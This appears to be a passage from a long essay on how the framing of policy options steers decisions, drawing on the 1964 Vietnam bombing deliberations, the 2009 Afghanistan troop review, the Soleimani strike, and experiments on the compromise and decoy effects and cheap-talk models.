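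On 24 November Johnson's senior advisers met without him. They agreed that South Vietnam would go on deteriorating under Option A, even with reprisals, and did not consider it further. All but Ball also agreed that losing the country would be more serious than the Working Group had said. Ball thought American prestige would suffer more if the United States tried B or C and failed. The rest could not settle on B or C. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, backed B, presumably because it was the option closest to what he wanted. McNamara and McGeorge Bundy favoured a firm version of C, and Rusk a more restrained one. Rusk argued that if they started with C they could still move up to the Chiefs' stronger programme, whereas if they started with B they would lose that choice. This flexibility is a real advantage of a middle course, whether or not the other options were included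 only to be rejected.

Three days later Maxwell Taylor, the ambassador in Saigon, joined them. He gave a bleak account of South Vietnam and urged them to adopt Option A for two months together with the first stages of C. The advisers accepted this, although they had just rejected A and the Working Group had thought that even an extended A offered no real prospect of a settlement. They eventually recommended a fourth course, between the option they considered hopeless and the one most of them preferred.

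Over the next few days they turned it into a plan with two phases. For the first thirty days, American aircraft would attack supply routes in Laos and the United States would answer major Viet Cong attacks with reprisals. In the second phase, American and South Vietnamese aircraft would bomb the North on a gradually increasing scale, provided that the Saigon government had improved. On or about 30 November, somebody softened the draft so that the president would commit himself to as little as possible. Somebody, perhaps the same person, also removed a summary of the Joint Chiefs' differing views. The Pentagon historians say that this presented "a united front to the President", though they were relying on the markings on one copy and were not certain that the advisers' meeting was responsible for the changes.

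Johnson met them for two and a half hours on 1 December. The handwritten notes cover the thirty-day programme in roughly the order of the paper and record no discussion of the overall concept. He approved the first phase and accepted the second in principle, but wanted the South Vietnamese to pull themselves together before he would authorise it. The historians did not have the White House records of the meeting, so they reconstructed it from the notes, the instructions Taylor later received and what the government did next.

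They conclude that the process prevented "any real Presidential choice among viable options", because every option Johnson received included greater pressure on the North. The advisers had rejected withdrawal almost as soon as anyone raised it. They had also set aside the massive intervention that the Joint Chiefs once wanted, because of its risk and cost. The Working Group had briefly considered two courses between those extremes as fallbacks but never developed them. One was to immediately cap American personnel in South Vietnam at a low level and build up a stronger base elsewhere, possibly in Thailand. The other was to bomb the North conspicuously for a short time, tell the world that Saigon's ineptness made the war unwinnable, and then negotiate a compromise.

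Either would have given Johnson a way to limit the American commitment without simply walking out, though both might have failed. The second seems especially doubtful, since the United States would have had to bomb a country on behalf of an ally it was publicly calling hopeless.

### Trick, shared belief or search for agreement

Option B is the best evidence that somebody slanted the papers. The drafters, most of whom preferred something gentler, made it harsher than its supposed sponsors wanted. Removing the Chiefs' views from the final paper also kept a disagreement from Johnson, at least in writing. But his advisers had told him in person about the drift towards C. McGeorge Bundy even invited him to stop it, which he would probably not have done if he were trying to rush Johnson into C. The drafters also did not get C as they had written it.

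The 1964 papers also fit the Gelb and Betts description only loosely. Their two unacceptable extremes are humiliating defeat and total war, and neither was one of the three options. Present policy took the place of defeat, because by then nearly everyone thought it would end that way. This made C look moderate compared with failing slowly or attacking quickly.

Shared belief explains much more. In September the administration had already agreed that it would probably have to put military pressure on the North, and the Working Group started from the assumption that such pressure was useful and necessary. Almost all of Johnson's advisers accepted the commitment in NSAM 288. Officials who think leaving is unthinkable can omit the case for it without conspiring to, by giving the job to one busy man and forgetting to follow up. But shared belief does not explain why A, B and C grew alike. If the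 members of the group had simply been convinced of C as first written, they would have had no reason to harden it.

The changes make more sense if the aim was agreement. Bundy altered his drafts in response to objections, many of the loudest from the Joint Chiefs. The advisers wanted to bomb the North for different reasons. The military wanted to cut the Viet Cong's supplies and destroy the North's capacity to support them. Most of the State Department and McNamara's civilian staff hoped to pressure the North gradually into a settlement. Taylor wanted to raise morale in Saigon, and Walt Rostow, who ran the State Department's planning staff, cared mainly about sending a signal. The Pentagon historians remark that there were almost more reasons than the policy required, and no common one. Advisers who disagreed about the purpose of the bombing could still agree on a first step, and Taylor's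 hybrid required little more than that.

Another possibility is that the group was following President Johnson's wishes as it understood them. The historians think it likely that some guidance was coming from the White House, and note that McGeorge Bundy was well placed to tell the others about the president's mood. They also list preconceptions among influential members, a bureaucratic tendency to compromise, and a shortage of practical alternatives as possible reasons the options narrowed, and do not choose between them. Gelb directed the Pentagon Papers, so his book with Betts is not an independent check on the historians' judgment. But Robert Johnson complained at the time that B and C were converging, which is harder to attribute to hindsight.

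An agreement of this kind can be weak and still hard to undo. The first phase, two missions of four aircraft a week over Laos, added little to what the United States was already doing. When the Viet Cong bombed an officers' billet in Saigon on Christmas Eve and killed two Americans, the administration decided against a reprisal. But by then American envoys had told allied governments to expect strikes on the North. By the end of January William Bundy, McNaughton and Taylor all thought the bombing had to go ahead whatever Saigon did, though Bundy claimed for it only "some faint hope of really improving" the situation. The administration began the bombing in February without the reforms Johnson had asked for. Rusk had promised in November to keep any one option from gathering irresistible momentum, but by that stage all three led to some form of pressure on the North.

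### McNamara's third course

A drafter can put his favoured option last instead of in the middle. A history website's reprint of *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965* includes a memo in which McNamara set out three courses for South Vietnam. The United States could cut its losses and withdraw, or continue at about the existing level with its forces limited to some 75,000. Or it could substantially expand the military pressure in both South and North while making a vigorous effort to start negotiations. McNamara favoured the third.

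This time withdrawal was the first option listed. McNamara gave it only part of a sentence, and did the same for staying at the present level, which he described as "holding on and playing for the breaks" while the American position probably weakened. He outlined the third option in detail, including the military and political moves, the likely reactions of the Soviet Union, China and the American public, and the chances of success. He expected a long war of attrition, admitted that troops once committed could not in practice be taken out, and thought the test of endurance might be as much in the United States as in Vietnam. But Johnson could not compare these drawbacks with those of withdrawing, because McNamara had not worked those out.

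McNamara's middle course also shows how far the starting point had moved. In November 1964 Option A meant present policy, which was advisers, covert operations and the occasional reprisal. The largest ground force in the Working Group's analysis was probably a single division, which the group saw mainly as a bargaining counter. Within a year, continuing at about the present level could mean 75,000 troops. The National Interest finds the same sort of middle option in the 2009 troop requests for Afghanistan. It argues that in Vietnam the middle option was usually a gradual increase, and that a president who keeps choosing the reasonable-looking step can make a very large commitment without quite noticing. Each step then becomes the present policy, and the next drafter builds the new options around it.

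McNamara could easily have put his own course in the middle by adding a larger one above it. An invasion of North Vietnam was an obvious candidate, but he mentions it only as something that might bring China into the war. He may have seen no need to include it as an option, or may not have wanted Johnson to think about it. The Vietnam papers cannot show how much the extra option would have affected Johnson's choice, because the drafters never changed an option's place in the list without changing much else about it. Experiments can test the effect of an option's place by changing nothing else.

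## Why people choose the middle: the experimental evidence

A researcher can test whether a third option changes the choice between two others by offering the two to one group and all three to a similar group. Marketing scholars have done this since at least the early 1980s, mostly with products such as beer and cameras, because companies want to know how a new model will affect sales of the old ones. A few researchers have since tested policies this way, and some have recruited officials and politicians as participants.

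### The compromise effect

The compromise effect is the tendency of an option to gain choosers when it becomes the middle of a set. In the ferry memo, let A be ending the service, B the half rate and C the twenty-year guarantee. Some people will choose C if they can, so B may lose choosers overall when C joins the list. Researchers therefore leave out the people who choose C and work out what share of the rest choose B. The effect occurs when that share is larger than B's share in a straight choice between A and B:

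P(B from A, B, C) ÷ [P(A from A, B, C) + P(B from A, B, C)] > P(B from A, B)

Here P(B from A, B, C) is the proportion of people who choose B when the list contains all three.

In *Choice in Context*, Simonson and Tversky (1992) reported 22 experiments, mostly on students at three universities on the American West Coast. In one, they offered Minolta cameras with the pictures, descriptions and prices from a shop's catalogue.

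| Camera | Price | Two on offer (106 people) | Three on offer (115 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-370 | $169.99 | 50% | 22% |
| Maxxum 3000i | $239.99 | 50% | 57% |
| Maxxum 7000i | $469.99 | not offered | 21% |

When students chose between two cameras, half chose the 3000i. When a third was added, 72% of those who chose one of the original two chose the 3000i (57 ÷ (57 + 22)).

This is odd, because people who want the most expensive camera presumably care about features, and most would otherwise have bought the 3000i. If all 21% had come from the 3000i, the shares would have been 50%, 29% and 21%, and its share of the choices between the original two cameras would have fallen to 37%. Instead, the X-370 lost far more choosers than the 3000i, although it was less like the new camera. The 3000i's total share rose from 50% to 57%, but a difference of that size between two groups of about a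 hundred people could easily be chance.

An extreme option can affect people's choices even when it is unavailable. In an earlier experiment by Simonson, people chose between a calculator battery that lasted 12 hours with a 2% chance of corrosion and one that lasted 14 hours with a 4% chance. When he also showed them a 16-hour battery with a 6% chance, but marked it as unavailable, the share choosing the 14-hour battery rose from 43% to 60%. A memo that lists a drastic option but marks it as illegal might have a similar effect.

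In these experiments, the "middle" option is the one between the others in price and quality, wherever it appears on the page. In Kissinger's joke about blindly choosing Option Two, the option is in the middle both on the page and in severity, because departments usually list courses from mild to drastic. McNamara's third course was both last on the page and the most drastic, so the compromise effect would have worked against it.

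Adding a third option can also make people less likely to choose the middle one. Simonson and Tversky offered three grades of petrol, with the lowest at $1.01 a gallon and the highest at $1.21. When the middle grade cost $1.08, 61% of people preferred it to the lowest when offered only those two, and its share of those two rose to about 70% when all three were offered. When it cost $1.14, its share fell from 42% to 32%. The third option made it easier to see that the middle grade was a good deal at $1.08 and a poor one at $1.14.

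Adding a middle option can also favor one extreme over the other. People choosing between a $39.99 cassette player and a $149.99 one split almost evenly. Adding a $64.99 player cut the cheapest one's share from 51% to 9%, while the most expensive lost only a few points and ended at 43%. Simonson and Tversky saw the same pattern with dental insurance and binoculars. They speculate that people see quality as the purpose of a purchase and price as only the means, so the lowest quality puts people off more than the highest price. If ministers think of a policy's aim and its cost in the same way, adding the half-rate subsidy to a list would mostly hurt the option of ending the ferry, and an official who wanted the half rate might get the twenty-year guarantee instead.

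### The decoy effect

A drafter can also help an option by listing a clearly worse version of it. For the half-rate subsidy, this could be the same subsidy paid through a new agency, which would give the islanders no more sailings and cost more to run. Nobody should prefer it to the ordinary half rate. But it is not worse in every way than ending the service, because the islanders would still have a ferry. Researchers call an option like this asymmetrically dominated, since one rival beats it on every count and the other does not. With D for the worse version, the decoy effect occurs when

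P(B from A, B, D) > P(B from A, B)

Here B has to gain share among all the choosers, whereas the compromise formula leaves out anyone who picks the new option. Most theories of choice do not allow such a gain, because they assume that adding an option can take choosers away from B but never bring it more.

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, gave 153 business students choices among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets. One six-pack of beer cost $1.80 and was rated 50 out of 100 for quality, while its competitor cost $2.60 and was rated 70. The researchers could add a decoy in any of four places to help the cheaper beer, and they used the same four placements for the other products.

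| Decoy for the cheaper beer | Price | Quality | Average gain for the favoured option, all products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same price, lower quality | $1.80 | 40 | 13 points |
| Same price, much lower quality | $1.80 | 30 | 13 points |
| Higher price, lower quality | $2.20 | 40 | 8 points |
| Higher price, same quality | $2.20 | 50 | 4 points |

On average, a decoy raised the share of the option it was meant to help by about 9 percentage points, although only 2% of the students chose a decoy. The gain ranged from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for television sets. The best decoys were as good as the favoured option on its strong point and worse on its weak one. The cheaper beer's weak point was quality, so adding an even worse beer at the same price made its quality seem less of a problem. The half-rate subsidy's weak point, compared with ending the service, is that it costs money. An official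 who favoured the subsidy would therefore probably do better to add the costly agency as a decoy than a version of the subsidy that cost the same and cut some sailings.

Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. They picked the favoured options 53% of the time, down from 56% with a decoy present. Huber and colleagues think the students had repeated their first answers, which would make the 3-point difference an underestimate of the decoys' effect. The small difference may also mean that a choice made with a decoy tends to last after the decoy is removed, which would help a drafter whose memo is reconsidered.

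In another experiment, Simonson and Tversky told students that some of them would receive $6 and could exchange it for an elegant Cross pen. About 36% wanted the pen. When the researchers also offered an unattractive pen from a lesser-known brand, 46% wanted the Cross pen and 2% wanted the other. The groups were too small to be sure that the increase wasn't due to chance.

### Explanations

Simonson and Tversky explain the compromise effect by loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. They argue that people compare the options and count each disadvantage as a loss. The cheapest camera has many fewer features than the most expensive one, which costs $300 more. The 3000i has only a moderate disadvantage against either of them, so it loses the least appeal if disadvantages count for more than advantages.

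People may also choose a middle option because it is easier to justify. They can say that it avoids the worst fault of each extreme, which is useful for ministers, who have to defend their decisions to colleagues and journalists. But *Context Effects without Context* (2005) shows that people also like an option whose own attributes are in balance, and that this balance changes how much having to justify a choice affects their dislike of extremes. So having to explain a decision to parliament will not necessarily move a minister towards the middle.

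People may also read the list as information. Some marketing scholars argue that a buyer who doesn't know how good a camera she needs, but knows she is a fairly average photographer, can sensibly pick the middle of what the shop sells. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Simonson and Tversky found the effect again when both groups had looked over five cameras, including the three in the test, before choosing, and so knew about the most expensive model. Reading the list this way may matter more in government, where officials decide what goes on it and a minister has good reason to think they have left out the unreasonable options. If the drafter included the twenty-year guarantee only so that it would be rejected, the minister would draw the wrong conclusion from a sensible assumption.

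A more recent model, in *Pairwise Attribute Normalization* (2019), does without loss aversion. An option's value comes from comparing it with each rival on each attribute and adding up the results:

V(x) = sum, over every rival y and every attribute n, of xₙ ÷ (xₙ + yₙ)

Suppose an official marks the ferry options for service and for saving money. Ending the subsidy gets 1 for service and 4 for saving, and the half rate gets 2 for each. Compared with each other, they tie at 1, since the half rate earns 2/3 + 2/6 and ending the subsidy earns 1/3 + 4/6. Now add the twenty-year guarantee, with 4 for service and 0.5 for saving. The half rate gains 2/6 + 2/2.5, or 1.13, from comparison with the guarantee, and ending the subsidy gains 1/5 + 4/4.5, or 1.09, so the half rate is now slightly ahead. If the guarantee had earned 1 for saving, both would have gained exactly 1 and remained tied. By this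 formula, the extreme option helps the middle one if it is a poor trade-off, as Kissinger's absurd alternatives were.

These explanations are compatible, and researchers have not settled on one. Koscielniak and Tyszka (2019), in *Nieistotne alternatywy wyboru mają znaczenie* ("Irrelevant alternatives matter"), found reports of the decoy effect in economics, politics, law and medicine, along with contradictory theories of its cause.

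### Where the effects weaken

*The Limits of Attraction* (2016) warns that the decoy effect is less robust than it looks. Most demonstrations describe two products by two numbers each, and people may handle such numbers in much the same way whether they refer to televisions or cameras. Reading a memo that describes its options in prose is a different task, so the effect may not carry over. A decoy's inferiority can influence a minister only if she notices that another option beats it outright, and Huber and colleagues expected readers to notice this less often when they have to compare more options on more attributes.

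Some results do not fit this criticism well. Simonson and Tversky gave people real paper towels and facial tissues to handle. The good towel took 52% of choices when the list also contained a poor tissue, and 63% when it contained a poor towel instead. The good tissue's share was 14 points higher with the poor tissue on the list than with the poor towel. Anyone can judge the quality of these everyday products by touch, yet the gains are about as large as those for the beers described with numbers.

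The decoy and compromise effects both persisted when Herne (1999) had people choose among gambles for real money. In *Decoy Effects in Choice Experiments and Contingent Valuation*, Bateman, Munro and Poe (2008) found that a decoy also changed choices between goods that nobody buys or sells, which are closer to what ministers usually decide about.

The effects are more likely when people are unsure how much they value the options. Someone who knows she wants a light camera has less need to compare it with a third. In government, this uncertainty probably matters more than the size of the stakes, because a minister may have no settled view on a payroll contract but often has a firm one on taxes.

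### Officials and politicians

Herne (1997), in *Decoy alternatives in policy choices*, tested both effects on policies instead of products and found that they could change people's choices, though the choices were hypothetical.

*Prospect Theory Goes Public* (Bellé, Cantarelli and Belardinelli, 2018) reports ten experiments from an online survey of 600 Italian public managers and employees. One tested a decoy by asking participants to choose a business newspaper subscription for their employer. One group could choose web access for €59 or print and web together for €125. The other group was also offered print alone for €125, the same price as the combined subscription. The odds of choosing the combined subscription were 1.59 times as high in the second group. If half of the first group had chosen it, that would mean about 61% of the second group did. The result shows that decoys can influence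 public servants, but the decision was minor, the options had stated prices, and the participants faced no opponents.

Two of the other experiments suggest that longer lists can backfire. In one, the public servants chose between keeping a computer contractor and switching to one that offered slightly better service at the same cost. Some were also told of a third firm that was as good as the present one and slightly cheaper. The odds of keeping the present contractor were 1.78 times higher in this group. In a similar experiment on faulty payroll software, adding a second possible repair made people much more likely to try neither and go straight to a new call for bids. A drafter who lists other attractive reforms alongside the one he favours may therefore make the minister more likely to leave things alone.

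Cantarelli, Belle and Belardinelli (2020), in *Behavioral Public HR*, later found that a decoy could also shift personnel decisions by public managers and employees. Their exercises meant to reduce bias eliminated the effect of framing the same outcome as a gain or a loss.

Researchers have studied framing in officials much more than the pull of the middle. The standard task involves a disease that will kill 600 people. One programme will certainly save 200 of them, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When Bellé and colleagues described the programmes by lives saved, 82% of the public servants chose the certain one. When they described the same programmes by deaths, 33% did. Expertise may not help much, since *Decision biases and heuristics among emergency managers* reports a framing effect among American county officials making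 decisions in their own field. *Systematic deviations from rational decision-making in public administration* (Belardinelli, 2020) reports an experiment on Italian local managers in which having to justify a decision did not reduce framing effects.

The largest study of politicians is of this kind. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave the same tests to sitting members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to citizens. The disease task had 154 politicians and 1,557 citizens. Another task, with 382 politicians and 4,415 citizens, described a government loan programme for small businesses that had failed to recover its original $500 million, and officials wanted a further $100 million to continue it. *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* gives the results.

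| Choice | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| The gamble, when the text described lives saved | 41% | 36% |
| The gamble, when the text described deaths | 80% | 71% |
| To extend the loan programme | 84% | 71% |

Sheffer and colleagues conclude that politicians are at least as prone to such errors as voters. They also found that politicians stick more firmly than voters to whatever policy is described to them as the status quo, which would favour a memo's "continue as at present" option.

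The loan result may instead mean that politicians trust a department's forecasts more than citizens do. The officials in the story predicted that the extra money would be recovered along with the earlier loss, so a politician who believed them had a good reason to say yes. Politicians were also no more likely to extend the programme when it had lost $200 million than when it had lost $50 million, although the size of the loss should matter to people who continue because of money already lost. If politicians do trust the forecasts more, they may be less likely to question a memo than people who rely on them to do so expect.

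The samples were also imperfect. Conservatives made up only 22% of the Canadian politicians in the second round, although they held 54% of the seats in the House of Commons. More importantly for options memos, none of the four tasks tested a middle option or a decoy, and Bellé and colleagues tested a decoy but not a middle option. The evidence that officials and politicians favour the middle because of its position therefore comes mostly from experiments with other people.

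### From a questionnaire to a president

The politicians in Sheffer's study answered on tablets and laptops during an hour-long interview. Two of the researchers write in Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (2018) that having expert advisers to guide their thinking does not seem to protect politicians. Their experiment cannot show that, because the politicians answered questions that did not include an adviser's view and could not put off their answers until a second meeting. An adviser might point out that the third option is there for show or mention a fourth, but might also prefer the middle option and make it look even better.

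Surveys resemble some government decisions fairly well. A minister reading alone at night about a subject she barely knows, and choosing among three courses that someone else selected, is much like a student comparing cameras. The resemblance is much weaker for a president who has thought about a war for months and argues about it with people who want different things. Johnson's advisers in 1964 could have agreed on a middle course because it required each of them to give up the least, even if none of them was subject to the compromise effect. A president's choice of Option B therefore does not show that its position influenced him.

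The experiments also measure groups, and a president is one person. In the camera experiment, the X-370's share fell from 50% to 22%, so at least 28 people in every hundred chose differently because of the third camera. The other 72 might have chosen the same camera without it. These figures don't show whether a third option would change a particular president's choice, or whether he would respond the same way on another subject.

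The effect could still help a department that sends its minister many papers. If the average gain of 9 percentage points that Huber and colleagues found held for memos, and the minister never noticed the decoys, a hundred papers would produce about nine extra decisions in the department's favour. An official who needs one particular answer would gain much less, because the chance of getting it would rise by only about 9 points.

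## What happens when the executive expects a loaded memo

Once a minister stops trusting a list of options, the middle one gains less from its position. If she learns that the drafter chose the other two to make his preferred option look good, she can cross them out and question the remaining one like any other recommendation.

Rejecting two bad options doesn't give the executive a good one, and usually only the drafter's office can develop one. Barack Obama had this problem in 2009. He and his advisers recognized that the options they received on Afghanistan were loaded, but he still spent much of the autumn trying to get another option.

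### Obama and the Afghanistan options

*Obama's Wars* (Woodward, 2010) is the fullest account of the review. It draws on meeting notes, memos and interviews with more than 100 people, most of them unnamed. Military officials talked to Woodward, but White House aides also helped him interpret their notes, so the book may reflect the aides' suspicion of the Pentagon more than the Pentagon's suspicion of them.

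In early 2009 the military wanted 30,000 more troops for Afghanistan. When Tom Donilon, the deputy national security adviser, asked for a breakdown, the immediate need fell to about 13,000. Douglas Lute, a general on the White House staff, noticed that this figure included no helicopters or medical evacuation. Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, withdrew the request because he no longer had confidence in the numbers, and the Pentagon came back with 17,000, which Obama approved in February. The changes could have been an honest mistake, but they left Donilon and others distrustful of Pentagon figures.

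In March Bruce Riedel, a former CIA officer running a review of the strategy, brought three military options to Obama's senior advisers. The United States could send no more troops and perhaps bring some home, send 4,000 trainers for the Afghan army, or send another 100,000 troops for a full counterinsurgency, a campaign to protect the population and win its support. Nobody had come close to advocating the 100,000. Gates remarked that Riedel had used "the classic Henry Kissinger model", with two ridiculous options and one in the middle. "Guilty as charged," Riedel replied. The advisers rejected the 100,000, and then all but Vice President Joe Biden backed the 4,000 trainers.

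Everyone recognised the device, and they chose the middle option anyway. Gates and the commanders had already recommended the trainers, so they had no reason to ask for anything else. Biden favoured something close to the lowest option and asked the others to note his dissent. But the joke let the advisers pass over a real difficulty. Riedel's first recommendation was a fully resourced counterinsurgency, and by the military's ratio of one soldier or policeman for every 40 to 50 people, 4,000 trainers were far too few. Nobody worked out an option between 4,000 and 100,000, and within months the new commander in Afghanistan, General Stanley McChrystal, was asking for the troops the strategy implied.

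McChrystal's assessment leaked to *The Washington Post* in late September, before he had presented any options to the president. Rosa Brooks, then an Obama appointee at the Pentagon, recalls in *Obama vs. the Generals* (2013) that gossip there had put his coming request as high as 80,000 troops. White House aides blamed the Pentagon for the leak and leaked their own claims that the generals were trying to box in the president. McChrystal then gave a speech in London that Obama's staff took as a public challenge.

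On 8 October McChrystal presented three options to the senior advisers: 10,000 to 11,000 troops, mainly as trainers; 40,000 to protect the population; or 85,000 for the same purpose. Woodward suspects that the 85,000 option was there to make 40,000 more appealing. McChrystal had just explained that by "defeating" the Taliban he meant only weakening them enough to stop them taking over much of the country. Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, asked whether he could do that with fewer troops, and he said he could not. The next day McChrystal told Obama that a different mission would need different resources, but showed him the same three numbers.

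General David Petraeus, McChrystal's superior, had by then discussed tactics with Lindsey Graham, a Republican senator. Graham advised him to offer the White House as many options as it liked, but to make clear the number of troops below which the military would fail, and to leave the president some room above it. Petraeus said the military needed 40,000 troops and that his minimum would probably be 30,000.

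Biden wanted a smaller option on the list. He worked with General James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, on a "hybrid" plan for 20,000 troops to hunt insurgents and train Afghans. The National Interest's *Obligatory Bob Woodward Post* (2010) quotes a newspaper account of Woodward's book in which Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said "We're not providing that", and Cartwright answered that he was not in the business of withholding options. Obama insisted on seeing the plan, so on 11 November Mullen presented four options.

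| Option | Extra troops | Position at the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85,000 | Mullen called it impossible, because the troops did not exist |
| 2 | 40,000 | McChrystal, Petraeus and Mullen wanted it |
| 2A | 30,000 to 35,000 | Gates had proposed it, leaving a decision on one more brigade until December 2010 |
| Hybrid | 20,000 | The commanders said it could not achieve the mission |

Petraeus cited a war game as evidence against the hybrid, and Obama accepted this at the meeting. Woodward calls the claim highly misleading because the exercise had been mostly discussion, and says the two people who might have pointed this out were absent. With the highest and lowest options gone, Obama asked whether 2A was simply Option 2 without the final brigade, and McChrystal agreed that it was. "You have essentially given me one option," Obama said. He also objected to a chart that showed American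 forces taking six years to return to their existing level of 68,000. Gates conceded that they owed him another option, but Woodward says they never provided one.

Obama got McChrystal to describe a smaller plan by asking, on 23 November, what the generals would do if Congress refused to pay for 40,000 troops. McChrystal said he would pull back to the main population centres, train Afghan forces and keep attacking enemy sanctuaries. Cartwright pointed out that this was essentially the hybrid. Petraeus thought it would lead to slow defeat, but several of Obama's aides found it plausible and wondered why the military had never offered it.

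Two days later Obama told Gates he would send 30,000. Gates also wanted 4,500 support troops and a 10 percent reserve. Obama calculated that this would bring the total to 37,500 and refused, though he allowed some of the reserve for exceptional needs. He told Gates that if he could not support 30,000, he would send 10,000 trainers and "just hope for the best". The smaller number looks like Obama's own straw option, meant to make 30,000 acceptable to the Pentagon, although he had told his aides the same day that sending 10,000 trainers would be politically easier, and Woodward thinks part of him wanted to do it.

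Obama dictated the orders himself on 27 November, in what Donilon called a "terms sheet". He wanted to weaken the Taliban, not defeat them, and ruled out full counterinsurgency and nation building. He set July 2011, about 18 months away, as the date the troops would begin to leave. He repeatedly struck out broader wording that Pentagon staff sent back.

Obama's military advisers did fairly well on troop numbers, since he settled on the minimum Petraeus had given Graham. A post on a Middlebury College site concludes from Woodward's account that they essentially boxed him in. Outside the Beltway's *Obama Drove Afghan Strategy Debate*, written when he announced the decision, cites newspaper reports that he took control of the process. These reports flattered Obama and relied partly on his advisers, but the timetable and the narrower mission do seem to have been his doing. A piece in Small Wars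 Journal was harsher, calling the terms sheet a mix of compromises between interest groups and not a coherent strategy.

The final number, 30,000, was also a middle option. Cartwright noticed that it lay exactly between McChrystal's 40,000 and the hybrid's 20,000. In October the middle figure had been 40,000, but once Mullen dismissed 85,000 and Obama got 20,000 onto the list, the middle moved down to Gates's range. Obama gave reasons unrelated to the number's place among the options, including the cost of the war and how much he could take on politically, and Cartwright thought he chose 30,000 to keep his team together. But Biden and Cartwright probably influenced the outcome by adding the hybrid, even though Obama did not choose it.

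### When both sides correct for each other

The generals did not think they had inflated their numbers. One retired general told Brooks that if the military asked for 40,000 troops, the White House would immediately say 20,000, because it assumed any military figure was too high. Another officer complained that the two sides then split the difference, although the right answer is not always in the middle. Brooks interviewed about a dozen senior officers, many of them anonymously, and they were describing a habit rather than a particular request. In 2009 Obama cut the request by a quarter rather than half. Scarborough's *Obama Ignores General's Advice On Troop Levels* reports that he later halved one when he decided to keep 5,500 troops in Afghanistan beyond his presidency.

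A former White House official told Brooks that an honest commander who needs 50,000 troops will ask for 100,000 if he expects the White House to halve whatever he requests. The military then starts inflating its requests, which the White House had suspected it of doing all along.

A fixed markup does little harm. If a commander who needs 50,000 troops asks for 100,000, a White House that knows he doubles his figures can halve the request and send what he needs. But suppose the staff assume that even his private estimate of 50,000 is too high and halve that too. He gets 25,000, so next time he asks for 200,000 to get 50,000. If the staff allow for that as well, he has to ask for 400,000.

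Commanders can inflate their troop requests only so far, since the United States does not have 400,000 spare troops. Before long, a commander who needs 30,000 and one who needs 50,000 will both ask for the largest number anyone might believe, and the president won't be able to tell from the request which commander he is dealing with.

The National Interest argues that this spiral does more damage than a straw option, because a president who recognises a straw option can correct for it. In the spiral, each side makes its own correction, and neither believes the other really wants the middle figure it presents.

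Economists have described more exactly what an adviser with his own interests can still communicate. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a sender who has information and a receiver who must act on the sender's report. The sender can say anything without penalty, and the receiver cannot check it.

Suppose a war needs between 0 and 100,000 troops, with every number equally likely, and only the general knows the number. The president wants to send exactly that many, but the general always wants to send 10,000 more, perhaps because he worries less about the cost. If the president believed whatever figure the general gave, the general would say 40,000 when the war needed 30,000. The president knows this, so he will not believe an exact figure.

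A vaguer report can still be truthful. Suppose the general says only whether the war needs more or fewer than 30,000 troops. If he says "below", the president sends 15,000, the average of the possible numbers, and if he says "above", the president sends 65,000. A general whose war needs 20,000 troops would like 30,000, which is closer to 15,000 than to 65,000, so he truthfully says "below". One whose war needs 40,000 would like 50,000, so he truthfully says "above". If the war needs exactly 30,000, the general would like 40,000, which is 25,000 away from both 15,000 and 65,000.

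In this example, N truthful categories are possible only if

2 × N × (N − 1) × b < 1

where b is the gap between what the two want, as a share of the whole range. With a gap of 10,000, b is 0.1 and the general can use at most two categories. With a gap of 2,000 he can use five. If the gap is 25,000 or more, the president learns nothing from him. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) sets out the extreme cases: an adviser who wants exactly what his principal wants can reveal everything, and one whose interests are directly opposed can reveal nothing useful. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof that such categories exist, but confirmed the result.

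The general loses from this too. If the war needs 90,000 troops, he can only say "above", and he gets 65,000. Crawford and Sobel show that, before the sender learns the facts, both sides would prefer the finest set of categories possible.

The Afghanistan review fits the model loosely. Obama accepted the generals' broad claims that the Taliban had the momentum and that he needed to send a substantial force, but he did not trust their exact figures. Unlike the president in the model, he could check some of them, as Lute had done in February when he looked for the helicopters. He could also ask someone else, and Cartwright gave him the hybrid. Small Wars Journal's *Book review* notes that George W. Bush turned to retired generals and think tanks in 2006 when the Pentagon did not give him the advice he wanted on Iraq. A president with other sources can make more use of a biased adviser, because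 the adviser has to expect that someone will check his numbers.

### The strike on Soleimani

Unlike Obama, who could not choose two of his four options, Donald Trump reportedly chose one that his staff had never expected him to take. In late December 2019, after violence by Iranian-backed groups in Iraq, Pentagon officials gave him a list of responses. Business Insider, citing *The New York Times*, reports that the list included strikes on Iranian ships, on missile facilities and on the militias. The most extreme option was to kill Qassem Soleimani, one of Iran's most senior generals.

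According to the *Times* report, reprinted by Firstpost, Pentagon officials since 2001 have often offered presidents improbable options to make others more palatable. On 28 December Trump rejected the option of killing Soleimani and authorised airstrikes on a militia instead. A few days later he watched television pictures of an attack on the American embassy in Baghdad, and by the evening of 2 January he had chosen the extreme option, which shocked top Pentagon officials. An American airstrike killed Soleimani in Baghdad on 3 January.

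The officials behind this report were anonymous, as Bloomberg's *Pentagon Officials Stunned by Trump's Order on Soleimani* points out, and they had an obvious reason to distance themselves from a dangerous decision. The administration gave a different explanation in statements collected by The Iran Primer (2020). Secretary of State Mike Pompeo called the threat from Soleimani "imminent", and Trump said that four embassies had been targets. According to The Times of Israel's *Advisers were concerned Iran no longer feared a US response* (2020), some advisers worried that Iran no longer expected Trump to retaliate because he had said so often that he did not want war. Trump may therefore have had reasons of his own for the strike. None of this shows why the option was on the list. The evidence that staff put it there for contrast is weaker than the evidence that they did not expect him to choose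 it.

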